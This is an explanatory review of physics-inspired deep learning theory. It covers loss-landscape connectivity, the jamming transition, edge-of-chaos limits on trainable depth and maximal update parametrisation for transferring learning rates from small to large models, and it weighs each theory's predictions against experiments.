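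The spin-glass model led to the correct conclusion that large networks reach similar, low losses from different starting points, but the mechanism it proposed was wrong. Experimenters had already noticed these similar losses, so the model mostly explained a known result after the fact. Experiments on large networks contradicted its new predictions about the loss at which training stops and the ridges of higher loss between solutions.

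Low-loss paths do not always connect solutions, however. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) constructs a two-layer network that has more weights than it needs, but whose best solutions are not all connected. *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021) identifies combinations of network width and batch size for which a search for such paths still left a high loss barrier between solutions. The broader claim that all solutions found by ordinary training lie in one connected region remains a hypothesis. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) supports it with a more reliable method for finding such paths.

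Even if the solutions are connected, training settles at one of them and hardly moves along the path. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) attributes this to curvature. Training noise shakes the weights, and if each weight has random variance σ², the average loss exceeds the loss at their average values by about σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures. Curvature typically rises along the path away from each end, so the noise pushes the weights back towards that end. This creates a barrier even though the loss along the path is level.

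### Jamming

Jamming, a different part of glass physics, better explains why large networks do not get stuck. Grains poured into a box fit without pressing on one another up to some density, beyond which they jam into a solid. In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018) treated each training example as a constraint, like the requirement that two grains must not overlap. Their loss is zero for any example the network classifies correctly by a set margin, and otherwise grows with the square of the shortfall.

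Their argument counts the directions in which the loss curves up or down. Suppose training is stuck at a small positive loss, with N weights and P examples, of which U remain unsatisfied. The Hessian is the sum of two parts. The first has positive curvature in at most U directions, one for each unsatisfied example, and is flat in the rest. The second is small but has negative curvature in about half of all directions. For this point to be a true minimum, the first part must cancel all the negative curvature in the second, so U must be at least N/2. Kinks in the ReLU function hold some directions in place, measured at 21% to 25% of the total, which lowers the requirement to about N/4. Since U cannot exceed P, no bad minimum can exist when N is larger than 4P.

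The argument therefore predicts that the number of unsatisfied examples jumps from zero to at least N/4 at a sharp threshold. In networks with about 8,000 weights and random data, it jumped from zero to about 0.75N when the number of examples reached roughly 23,000. The argument predicted the jump in advance, but its formula poorly estimated where the jump would occur, because it only ruled out bad minima below 2,000 examples. Depth made little difference. The jump also appeared when networks classified handwritten digits as odd or even, but they needed far fewer weights than for random data.

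The double-descent peak that the same group measured in late 2018 lies at this threshold. Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) showed in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* that stopping training early removes the peak. They left open how to predict the threshold from the structure of the data, which an engineer would need to know to choose a network's size in advance.

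Jamming also offers another possible explanation for the 2014 result. The networks Choromanska and colleagues trained ranged from fewer than 3,000 weights to more than 50,000. Losses may have clustered more tightly in the larger networks because these had enough weights to fit nearly every example.

The argument holds only if the output responds to all the weights. If badly chosen initial weights stop signals from passing through the layers, the effective number of weights can fall to one, and training can get stuck however large the network is. The argument also gives no guarantee for large language models, which usually train on far more words than they have weights and do not fit their data exactly.

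### Dense regions of good solutions

Many different solutions can fit the data, and Carlo Baldassi, Riccardo Zecchina and coworkers studied which ones training finds in small networks that classify random patterns. Gabrié and colleagues, including Zecchina, report in a review that efficient algorithms end up in rare regions where many other solutions lie close by, rather than finding the most numerous kind of solution. Efficient algorithms for such problems existed by 2006, about a decade before this theory, so the theory explained their success after the fact.

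It did lead to a new training method. In 2016 Pratik Chaudhari and colleagues, including Baldassi and Zecchina, published Entropy-SGD, which replaces the loss by a score for the whole neighbourhood of the weights w:

score(w) = ln of the integral over w′ of exp( −L(w′) − (γ/2) |w′ − w|² )

The score is high when many nearby settings w′ also have a low loss, and γ determines how near they must be. Entropy-SGD reached about the same test error as well-tuned ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A later method, sharpness-aware minimisation, computes the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher and applies it to the current weights. It lowered test error on several image benchmarks but needed about twice the computation per step. Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced it in 2021 and motivated it with a statistical bound on test error rather than with the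 physics of dense regions.

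## The edge of chaos: how deep a network can be trained

The jamming argument assumes that a network's output responds to all of its weights. This assumption can easily fail in a network with many layers. If each layer halves the difference between two inputs, twenty layers shrink it about a millionfold, and the network gives almost the same output for a photograph of a cat as for one of a car. In 2016 two overlapping groups at Google and Stanford calculated how many layers such differences persist through in a network with random initial weights, and used this to predict how many layers a network can have before training fails.

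### How signals pass through random layers

*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) considered a fully connected network with N units in each layer. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called its *bias*, and passes the total, its *pre-activation*, through a nonlinear function φ, here tanh. The initial weights and biases are Gaussian random numbers with variances σ_w²/N and σ_b², respectively.

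Let q be the average squared pre-activation in a layer, which measures the size of the signal. Each pre-activation is a sum of many independent random terms, so in a wide layer the pre-activations follow a Gaussian distribution with variance q. That is enough to calculate q in the next layer:

q(next) = σ_w² × average of φ(√q z)² + σ_b²

where z is a standard Gaussian number. After a few layers, often only four, q settles at a fixed value q*, however large or small the input was.

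Now send two inputs through the same network, and let c be the correlation between their pre-activations, with 1 for identical signals and 0 for unrelated ones. Once both signals have settled at size q*,

c(next) = [ σ_w² × average of φ(u₁) φ(u₂) + σ_b² ] / q*

where u₁ and u₂ are Gaussian numbers with variance q* and correlation c. Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 always leads to c = 1. For nearly identical inputs, suppose the pre-activations of one unit differ by a small amount δ. The unit's outputs then differ by φ′δ, where φ′ is the slope of φ at that point. Each unit in the next layer adds up N such differences with random weights, so the average squared difference changes by the factor

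χ₁ = σ_w² × average of φ′(√q* z)²

In the ordered phase, χ₁ is below 1, so small differences shrink from layer to layer and all inputs end up looking the same. In the chaotic phase, χ₁ is above 1, and small differences grow until c settles at a value c* below 1, which is the same for every pair of inputs. The edge of chaos is the line χ₁ = 1 in the plane of weight and bias variances. With a bias variance of 0.05, tanh networks reach it at a weight variance of about 1.76. In simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer, the signal sizes and correlations lay close to the curves that Poole and colleagues had calculated without fitting any constants.

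"Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos" is mainly about what deep networks can compute. When a circle of inputs was sent through random networks in the chaotic phase, the curve became more and more tangled, and its total curvature grew exponentially with depth. Chaos therefore seemed to be an advantage, although a complicated function is useful only if training can shape it to the task.

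### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned to training. They showed that the correlation of two inputs approaches its final value exponentially with the number of layers l:

|c − c*| is proportional to exp(−l/ξ_c)

ξ_c is a depth, measured in layers. In the ordered phase, a small difference changes by the factor χ₁ at each layer, so ξ_c = −1/ln χ₁. The formula for the chaotic phase replaces χ₁ with σ_w² times the average of φ′(u₁) φ′(u₂), taken at the correlation c*. In both phases, a network much deeper than ξ_c erases information about how similar two inputs were, so its outputs for two pictures of the digit 7 are as alike as its outputs for a 7 and a 2. ξ_c is infinite at the edge of chaos.

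The gradient has a similar problem. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes it, starts at the output and works back through the same weights and slopes φ′, so the average squared gradient also changes by a factor of χ₁ per layer. Over 240 layers, χ₁ = 0.9 shrinks it to about 10⁻¹¹ of its value at the output, and the first layers hardly learn. With χ₁ = 1.1 it grows about nine billion times, and a training step that suits the last layers is far too large for the first ones. To derive this factor, Schoenholz and colleagues had to treat the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, although they are the same weights. The gradients they measured in random networks of 240 layers still agreed well with the calculation.

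Vanishing gradients had been a familiar problem since the early 1990s, so the theory explained them after the fact, but its prediction about depth was new.

### The test of trainable depth

Schoenholz and colleagues reasoned that a network can learn only if differences between inputs survive to the output and gradients survive to the first layer, so its depth should not be much larger than ξ_c. To test this, they trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with weight variances from 1 to 4 and a bias variance of 0.05. They used both stochastic gradient descent and RMSProp, an algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight.

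Shallow networks trained over a wide range of weight variances, and the range narrowed towards the edge of chaos as the depth increased. The limit lay near 6ξ_c for both datasets, both algorithms and different training times. In the ordered phase this gives:

| χ₁ | ξ_c (layers) | Greatest trainable depth, 6ξ_c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.4 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 9.5 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 597 |

The last figure exceeds the depth of any network in the test. Schoenholz and colleagues took the factor of 6 from the experiments and could not explain it. At the depth this factor gives, a difference between inputs has shrunk about 400-fold. But the theory determined in advance how the limit varies with the initial weights, so that part counts as a forecast.

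The experiment measured whether networks could fit their training data, and those that trained reached 100% accuracy on it. On test images, they reached 98% accuracy for MNIST but a poor 55% for CIFAR-10.

A more surprising prediction was that even slight *dropout* should limit the trainable depth. Dropout is a common way to reduce overfitting that switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Two copies of the same image then pass through different sets of active units and come out different, so the sharp transition disappears and ξ_c is finite at every setting. In the experiments, switching off as little as 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and the calculated ξ_c, multiplied by the same factor of 6, matched the trainable region well.

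The dropout experiment also separated two possible causes of failure, unstable gradients and the loss of correlations between inputs. Near the old critical point, dropout leaves the size of the gradients stable but destroys the correlations. If vanishing and exploding gradients were the only obstacle, much deeper networks should have trained.

### Ten thousand layers

In a convolutional network, the standard type for images at the time, each unit receives input from only a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same small grid of weights, the *kernel*, at every position. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) found in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* that these networks have the same edge of chaos as fully connected ones. They trained networks of 10 to 600 layers on MNIST, and the limit of 6ξ_c again matched the results. This is stronger evidence than the original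 test, because the factor 6 came from a different kind of network.

Starting at the edge of chaos was not enough to train much deeper networks. χ₁ is an average, so a layer with χ₁ = 1 may still stretch the signal in some directions and shrink it in others, and these distortions multiply over thousands of layers. *Orthogonal* weights, which rotate a signal without changing its length, avoid this as long as the signal stays in the nearly straight part of the tanh curve. In a 4,000-layer network on MNIST, orthogonal weights gave 95% accuracy after 10,000 training steps, while independent Gaussian weights gave less than 60% after 90,000.

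However, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell with depth, and a network of 8,192 layers did only slightly better than a fully connected one. According to the theory, this happens because each layer averages over neighbouring positions, which blurs the signal slightly, and after thousands of layers only the spatially uniform part remains. Xiao and colleagues prevented the blurring by putting all the initial weight at the centre of each kernel. With this initialization, they trained a plain convolutional network of 10,000 layers to 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. Deeper networks did not need more passes through the training data.

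In this case, engineers learned what to change from a calculation on random networks. The change worked, but it did not make the networks better at recognising images. Test accuracy stopped improving somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers. A 50-layer version that kept the images at a higher resolution reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10.

### Why few engineers needed it

By 2016 engineers already had other ways to train deep networks, and some of the best image networks had hundreds of layers. These networks used two techniques from 2015. *Residual connections* add a layer's input to its output, so the signal can bypass the weights. *Batch normalisation* rescales each unit's values across the current batch of examples. Xiao and colleagues found that extra depth eventually stopped improving the test accuracy of their plain networks, so they suggested that these techniques probably do more than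 make training possible.

The slope of a ReLU is 1 for half of its inputs and 0 for the other half, so χ₁ = σ_w²/2, and the edge of chaos lies at σ_w² = 2. Kaiming He and colleagues had already recommended this value in 2015, on the simpler grounds that it keeps the size of the signal constant. The theory of Schoenholz and colleagues did not cover ReLU units, whose signals can grow without limit.

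The theory also describes a network only before its first training step, not how its weights change during training. Settings on the edge of chaos can be equally critical but train differently. In *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks*, Bukva, de Gier and colleagues (2023) trained 100-layer tanh networks at many points along the edge of chaos. They expected training to suffer once the weights were large enough to push many units onto the flat ends of the tanh curve, where gradients are tiny. They calculated that this would begin at a weight variance of about 2.0. With a typical learning rate, accuracy on MNIST dropped above a variance of about 2.5, but with smaller learning rates the drop came at variances up to ten times the predicted value. They concluded that starting at the edge of chaos is necessary but not sufficient for training very deep networks of this kind.

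### Networks of finite width

Real layers have a limited number of units, so the infinite-width calculation can put the edge of chaos in the wrong place. Thurn, Jefferson and Erdmenger (2024), in *Opening the Black Box*, replaced the calculation with a measurement. For each layer of an untrained deep network, they trained a small auxiliary network to reconstruct the layer's input from its output. If the reconstructed images stop changing before the last layer, information about the input has been lost and the deep network will not train. One pass through the data was enough to predict whether a network would train, up to a hundred times faster than training it. The method also extended to residual and convolutional networks.

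Researchers disagreed about how far the edge itself moves. Calculations averaged over many random networks showed no shift proportional to 1/N, while simulations showed the transition at larger weights than expected. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) traced the disagreement to the difference between an average network and a typical one.

Suppose each layer multiplies the squared distance between two inputs by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average squared distance over many networks stays the same at every depth, but only because a few networks have mostly 1.5s and end up with large distances. A typical network has about as many 1.5s as 0.5s, and each pair of them multiplies the squared distance by 0.75. After 20 layers, its squared distance is down to about 6% of the original value.

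In a network of width N, the fluctuations between layers are small but have the same effect. Caesar calculated that the logarithm of the squared distance changes on average by

ln χ₁ + a₁/N per layer

where a₁ is negative, about −1.7 for tanh units with a bias variance of 0.05. To preserve the distance in a typical network, χ₁ must therefore be slightly above 1. This moves the edge of chaos from a weight variance of 1.76 to about 1.76 + 8/N. The average over networks has its critical point on the other side of the infinite-width line. Its shift is hard to see in the earlier calculations, because it becomes distinct from other small corrections only when the depth is comparable to the width. Since an engineer trains one network at a time, the typical value is the relevant one.

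Simulations agreed with the formula within statistical error at widths of 256 and above. At width 64, the edge moved by 0.14, compared with a calculated 0.12. This shift has a large effect on gradients in deep, narrow networks. For a network of width 64 on the infinite-width line, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output is 8% of its value at the output. On the corrected line, it is 83%.

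Caesar then trained tanh networks of width 64 on MNIST for two passes through the data, without residual connections or normalisation. The table gives the average test accuracy of 100 networks for each rule. The rules in the last two rows also use a calculated point on the edge of chaos and a separate setting for the first layer.

| Initial weights | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Default of the PyTorch software library (σ_w² = 1/3) | 11.4% | 11.4% |
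| LeCun's rule (σ_w² = 1) | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| He's rule (σ_w² = 2) | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| Infinite-width edge of chaos | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| Finite-width edge of chaos | 95.2% | 90.3% |

Schoenholz and colleagues would have predicted the failure of the PyTorch default. At that setting χ₁ is at most 1/3, so 6ξ_c is about five layers. The 11.4% accuracy is the score for answering "1" to every image. The finite-width correction made no detectable difference to final accuracy. At 96 layers, the gap between the last two rows is smaller than its statistical error. At 32 layers, the correction saved about five training steps out of 164. Most of the improvement over the standard rules came from the position on the line and the first-layer setting.

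### Is criticality best for computation?

The forecast of trainable depth is much narrower than the claim that made the edge of chaos famous. *Dynamical criticality* (Roli, Villani and colleagues, 2015) calls that claim the criticality hypothesis, which holds that systems between order and disorder have the greatest computational abilities and the best balance of robustness and flexibility. The paper describes the hypothesis as a candidate for a general law of adaptive complex systems.

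The hypothesis owes much to Langton's *Computation at the Edge of Chaos* (1990). Langton studied *cellular automata*, rows or grids of cells that each take one of a few states. A fixed table gives each cell's next state based on the states of its neighbours. He sorted the tables by λ, the fraction of entries that lead to any state other than one chosen "quiescent" state. At low λ, activity soon died out or settled into a repeating pattern, and at high λ it looked random. In between, activity took much longer to settle. In a ring of 128 cells, it took about 60 steps at λ = 0.40 and almost 1,000 at λ = 0.45. Computation requires a system to store, transmit and modify information, and Langton argued that all three are easiest near this transition.

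Long-lasting patterns are not necessarily useful computation. Norman Packard tested the idea by evolving cellular automata to decide whether more than half of the cells start in state 1, and reported that evolution favoured rules near the critical values of λ, roughly 0.25 and 0.80. In *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993) ran a similar experiment, but their successful rules were much closer to λ = 0.5. There is a mathematical reason to expect this, since the task treats 0s and 1s alike, and a rule that does the same has as many 1s as 0s in its table, which makes λ = 0.5. Mitchell and colleagues also pointed out that rules with the same λ can behave very differently, and that Langton's averages showed no sharp transition.

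The idea had more success with *recurrent* networks, which feed their units' outputs back into the network and so retain traces of earlier inputs. Bertschinger and Natschläger (2004), in *Real-Time Computation at the Edge of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, calculated the boundary between order and chaos for random networks of on-off units. They found that only networks near this boundary could perform complex computations on a series of inputs. This makes sense for tasks that need memory, because in the ordered phase the trace of an old input fades quickly, and in the chaotic phase later disturbances swamp it.

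Cramer, Stöckel and colleagues (2019), in *Control of criticality and computation in spiking neuromorphic networks with plasticity*, found that whether criticality helps depends on the task. They used a chip with 32 electronic neurons and controlled the network's distance from criticality through the strength of the input. When the task was to add up the last n bits received, the network did best near criticality for n = 25, but further away for n = 5, which requires less memory. General measures of information processing still peaked near the critical point, so on this chip maximum capacity did not mean the best performance on a given task. This weakens the argument of *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2019), which extends the hypothesis to deep image networks on the basis of a proof that information-processing power is greatest at the edge of chaos.

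These results better fit the weaker claim that harder tasks favour networks closer to criticality. In *Intrinsic noise and deviations from criticality in Boolean gene-regulatory networks* (2016), networks of on-off units learned fastest when they were slightly on the ordered side of the transition, and the best setting moved closer to the transition for larger networks and more complex tasks. In *The dynamical regime and its importance for evolvability, task performance and generalization* (2021), simulated agents also evolved to the ordered side, and the harder of two tasks brought them closer to the transition. It would count against this claim if networks solved a hard task best when far from criticality. The task would have to be ranked as hard before the test, because otherwise any failure of the claim could be blamed on the task being too easy.

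The results on trainable depth show that criticality helps signals and gradients get through many layers, but not that it makes the trained network compute better. With ten layers, the 6ξ_c rule allows training at any χ₁ between about 0.55 and 1, and most of that range is far from critical. Schoenholz and colleagues did observe faster training closer to the edge of chaos. To support the claim that criticality improves computation, an experiment would have to compare networks that all train successfully and find that the ones nearest criticality perform best on new data.

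Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, applied the idea of an edge of chaos to a network's training data rather than to the network itself. They trained small GPT-2-type language models to predict cellular automata, one rule per model. They then retrained only each model's input and output layers and tested it on visual patterns and chess moves. Models trained on complex or chaotic automata generally did better than those trained on uniform or repetitive ones, but some chaotic rules gave poor results on the harder tasks. They concluded that there is a "sweet spot" of complexity, and suggested that the chaotic rules that gave poor results were too random to predict.

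That explanation came after the results, and it is doubtful. Each rule is a table of eight entries, so a model that learned the table could predict even a chaotic automaton one step ahead. The experiment also did not measure whether the models were near a transition between order and chaos. A fairer test of the sweet spot would be to choose a measure of complexity, use it to rank rules that nobody has trained a model on, and then check whether models trained on the middle-ranked rules perform best.

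## Very wide networks: carrying settings from small models to large ones

The edge-of-chaos calculation describes a wide network before training starts, but choosing a learning rate also requires knowing how the network changes during training. The best rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one, and training a large language model dozens of times to find a better rate is too expensive. Theorists who studied training in the infinite-width limit found a way to search for the large model's rate on a small model. They first had to distinguish between two such limits, only one of which allows a network to learn features.

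### Lazy and rich training

A network with one hidden layer of n = 10,000 units can output the sum of the units' contributions divided by either √n or n.

Dividing by √n gives the output a sensible size before training. The contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so 10,000 of them add up to about 100, and the output is about 1. To change the output by 1, training has to change the sum by 100. Gradient descent pushes every unit in the direction that helps, so the changes add up instead of cancelling, and each unit needs to change by only 0.01. In a wider network, each unit changes less. In the limit of infinite width, the hidden units stay as they were at initialisation, and training becomes regression with the fixed neural tangent kernel. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues called this *lazy* training in 2019.

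Dividing by n makes the initial output about 0.01. To change it by 1, training must change the sum by 10,000, an average of 1 per unit. The change per unit is the same at any width, so the hidden units can learn features even in the limit, provided the learning rate is high enough to move them that far. Theorists call this regime *rich*.

The same choice matters in networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat's group in which a student network with 200 hidden units learns from a teacher with three. When they multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with the teacher's. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved. Real networks learn features, so kernel theory often overestimates how much data they need.

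### Why the learning rate depends on width

In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out how to set the initial weights and learning rate of every layer so that a deep network stays in the rich regime as it gets wider. Settings like these, chosen before training, are called *hyperparameters*, and a rule for adjusting them to the size of the model is called a *parametrisation*. Yang and Hu named theirs the *maximal update parametrisation*, or µP.

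The rule for Adam, the usual algorithm for training language models, follows from a short calculation. The pre-activation z of a hidden unit is the sum of n products w_j h_j, where each incoming value h_j is about 1 in size. At initialisation the weights have random signs and variance 1/n, so z is about 1 at any width. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to z, the gradient for the weight w_j is g h_j. Adam divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so it moves every weight by about η, the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. For the same input, one step then gives

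change in z = −η × sign(g) × (|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |h_n|) ≈ ±ηn

All the terms have the same sign because Adam computed the step from the same inputs that now multiply it. The change therefore grows in proportion to the width n, so the learning rate must be proportional to 1/n to keep the change constant.

A learning rate of 0.004 at width 256 changes z by about 256 × 0.004, or 1, per step. At width 8,192 the same rate would change z by about 33, and training would probably fail. This network is 32 times wider, so µP divides the rate by 32, to 0.000125, and z again changes by about 1.

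The input layer of a language model, the *embedding*, needs no such correction. It is a table with one list of n numbers for each word or word fragment, and looking up a list involves no sum over the width. The output layer does sum over n units, so its learning rate falls as it does for the hidden layers. Its initial weights must also be smaller than usual, with variance proportional to 1/n² instead of 1/n. This makes each unit's contribution proportional to 1/n, as in the rich regime.

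| Layer | Initial variance | Adam rate at width 256 | Adam rate at width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | independent of n | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Hidden | proportional to 1/n | 0.004 | 0.000125 |
| Output | proportional to 1/n² | 0.004 | 0.000125 |

Most engineers used one learning rate for all layers, but no single rate works well in a wide network. At 0.004 the hidden layers become unstable, and at 0.000125 the embedding learns 32 times more slowly than it should.

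Under µP, each layer changes by about the same amount per step at every width. As the network widens, training approaches a fixed limiting process, and the graph of final loss against the base rate (here 0.004) approaches a fixed curve. The base rate that gives the lowest loss therefore hardly changes once the network is wide enough, so an engineer can look for it on a small model, a method called *hyperparameter transfer*.

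### Tests on BERT and GPT-3

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) derived the Adam rule and tested whether settings transferred between networks of many sizes. In a small image classifier with standard settings, the best learning rate changed about tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192. Under µP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192.

They then chose settings for BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters (adjustable numbers), by trying 256 combinations on a model with 13 million parameters. This search took about as much computation as training BERT-large once. With the best of these settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. When they copied settings from the small model without using µP, training diverged.

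The largest test used the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues searched for settings on a model with 40 million parameters and a width of 256 instead of 4,096. The search took 7% of the computation needed to train the large model. With the settings they found, the large µP model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 when they retrained GPT-3 with its original settings. On a range of language tasks, the µP model was about as good as the published GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters. But the µP model and the retrained model differed in more than their settings. The retrained model mistakenly used a different way of encoding word positions, and the µP model ran at higher numerical precision because training kept diverging at the lower one.

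The stability of the best learning rate still counts as a forecast, because the powers of n came from theory, the constants came from the small model, and nobody fitted anything to the large one. It is also clearly useful to engineers, who can choose the rate before starting the expensive training run.

Yang and colleagues did not expect settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout, to transfer from small models to large ones, because the right values depend on the data as well as the model. In the BERT experiments they also changed the depth, which their theory did not cover.

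### Deeper networks and mixtures of experts

In a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, residual connections add each block's output to a running total h:

h(next) = h + L^(−α) × block(h)

L is the number of layers, and α determines how much each block contributes. Setting α = 0.5 keeps the total stable if the contributions are random and partly cancel, but α has to be 1 if they line up. In 2023 Yang and coworkers argued that 0.5 works best in practice and that no value allows true transfer across depth. But Blake Bordelon and coworkers concluded from the infinite-depth limit that networks learn better with α = 1.

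*Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two values of α in transformers with 2 to 128 layers. The best learning rate stayed the same across depths only with α = 1, and the paper named the resulting parametrisation CompleteP. In models with 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than µP to reach a given loss at the best shape, which had 32 layers, and 34.4% less at 179 layers.

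Their explanation is that α = 0.5 makes deep networks partly lazy. The output of a block depends on products of its weights, so when training changes two weights at once, the change in output has a part proportional to each weight change and a part proportional to their product. The ratio of the second part to the first scales as L^(α−1). With α = 0.5, this ratio shrinks eightfold between 2 and 128 layers, and each block behaves more and more like a linearised network. With α = 1, the ratio does not change with depth. Dey and colleagues present this explanation as a heuristic. They derived their rules for a fixed amount of training data, but the rules also worked when the data grew with the model.

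Many recent language models are *mixtures of experts*. Each layer contains many small networks, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each word fragment. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) still called µP for such models an open challenge. Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) extended CompleteP to these models in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*. They used *dynamical mean-field theory*, a method from the physics of spin glasses that follows the average behaviour of a large system over time.

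Jiang and colleagues calculated that in the limit, training depends on the fraction of experts in use but not on how many experts there are or how large each one is. Counting powers of the width, as in the derivation of µP, could not have shown this. In experiments, the best learning rate and initial weight size carried over from small models to models with about 2 billion parameters as they varied the width, depth, number of experts and expert size. They kept the fraction in use fixed, as the theory requires, and trained every model on a billion word fragments, far fewer than are used to train a commercial model.

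### Use by AI companies

Evidence of commercial use of µP is patchy, because many companies do not publish how they train their models. *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 models Command A, from Cohere, and Falcon-H1 used variants of µP. It also reports that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, that Grok-2's configuration files suggest the model used µP, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites *Tensor Programs V*, some of whose authors worked at OpenAI.

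Other developers, including DeepSeek, measured the best learning rate at several small sizes, fitted a curve and extended it to the large model. This method needs no theory of width, so it is the natural baseline to compare µP against. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) point out that fitting such a curve requires searches that take a lot of compute, and that the curve may not hold outside the measured range.

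### What makes the transfer work?

Yang and colleagues argued that µP is the only parametrisation that allows transfer across width. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), Everett, Xiao and colleagues contradicted this with tens of thousands of training runs on transformers of up to 26.8 billion parameters. They gave each type of layer its own learning rate, tuned the constants on a small model, and found that all four parametrisations they tried allowed transfer. With the standard parametrisation, the best base learning rate varied as the width to the power −0.05, so it fell by only about 16% when the width grew 32-fold.

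At the largest size, the standard parametrisation reached a lower loss (2.572) than µP (2.599). A standard model with 15.3 billion parameters also beat the µP model with 26.8 billion. Everett and colleagues argue that the 2022 comparison gave µP an advantage, because only the µP models had separate learning rates for different layers and constants tuned on a small model.

This refutes the claim that µP is unique, but it supports the reasoning behind the learning rates. The rates that Everett and colleagues recommend for the standard parametrisation are constant for the embedding and proportional to 1/n elsewhere, as in the table above. The remaining difference, µP's smaller initial output weights, seems to matter little. Kalra and Barkeshli tried all 16 combinations of the four differences between µP and a standard parametrisation whose learning rates all shrink as 1/n. Keeping the embedding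 rate constant was enough to make the standard version transfer about as well as µP. Lowering the embedding's learning rate in µP made training unstable. Their models had at most about a billion parameters, and they ran each setting only once.

Weight decay poses a more serious problem for the theory. This common technique shrinks all weights slightly at each step, multiplying them by 1 − ηλ in the usual software, where λ is the strength of the decay. Several groups had found that µP transfers well only if λ goes up when η goes down. In the example above, λ rises from 0.1 at width 256 to 3.2 at width 8,192, which keeps ηλ at 0.0004.

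Kosson and colleagues explained why this conflicts with µP. At width 256 the initial weights have a typical size of 1/16, so a step of 0.004 changes them by 6.4%. At width 8,192, µP's step changes them by only 1.1%. This reduction makes sense as long as the steps line up with the inputs and the weights do not. But after a while the weights consist mostly of accumulated steps, and they line up with the inputs about as well as a new step does. Each step should then change the weights by the same percentage at every width. Weight decay does this because the weights eventually settle at a size where the relative change per step is proportional to √(ηλ), which is the same for both networks.

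On this account, µP's lower learning rate helps only early in training, much like *warm-up*, which means starting with a low learning rate and raising it. To test this, Kosson and colleagues trained language models without µP's lower rates and added a warm-up in which the rate rose exponentially. With this method, the learning rate could transfer well from small models to large ones, although the warm-up sometimes needed tuning and training was less stable at high rates. Simply lengthening the usual linear warm-up did not work. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites evidence that µP helps mainly early in training and that weight decay must be adjusted for it to help for longer.

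Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because the main experiments by Everett and colleagues used none. Kalra and Barkeshli also found that it could not fix an unstable parametrisation. Kosson and colleagues reply that without weight decay the weights keep growing, which also makes the relative changes more similar across widths. An engineer can use both findings by scaling the learning rates with µP and keeping ηλ constant. This recipe is less reliable when the amount of data grows with the model. In that case, Kalra and Barkeshli found that more weight decay made large models more sensitive to small errors in the transferred learning rate.

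The derivation also assumes a fixed number of training steps while the width grows without bound, whereas in practice language models train for more steps than they have units in a layer. It does not show how wide a network must be before its best learning rate settles. Transfer is useful only if the best rate settles at a small width while the loss keeps improving with size. Yang and colleagues called this combination a theoretical puzzle and left it open.

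Soufiane Hayou solved part of the problem in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), which proved that the best learning rate converges as width grows in networks without nonlinear functions. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a few statistics settle quickly as networks widen and roughly determine the best settings, but they agree that the theory does not fully explain why transfer works.

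With some newer training algorithms, settings fail to transfer because real networks differ from the infinite-width limit. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) studied algorithms such as Shampoo and SOAP, which process the gradients of a whole weight matrix together. Under µP, the best learning rate for some of them still changed with width. Dividing each matrix into blocks of fixed size, or explicitly controlling the size of each update, largely fixed the problem.

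### Physics, probability theory and engineering

µP rests mainly on a fact from probability theory, that n random terms add up to about √n while n aligned terms add up to about n. Yang's Tensor Programs papers turned this into a general method for following such sums through a network during training.

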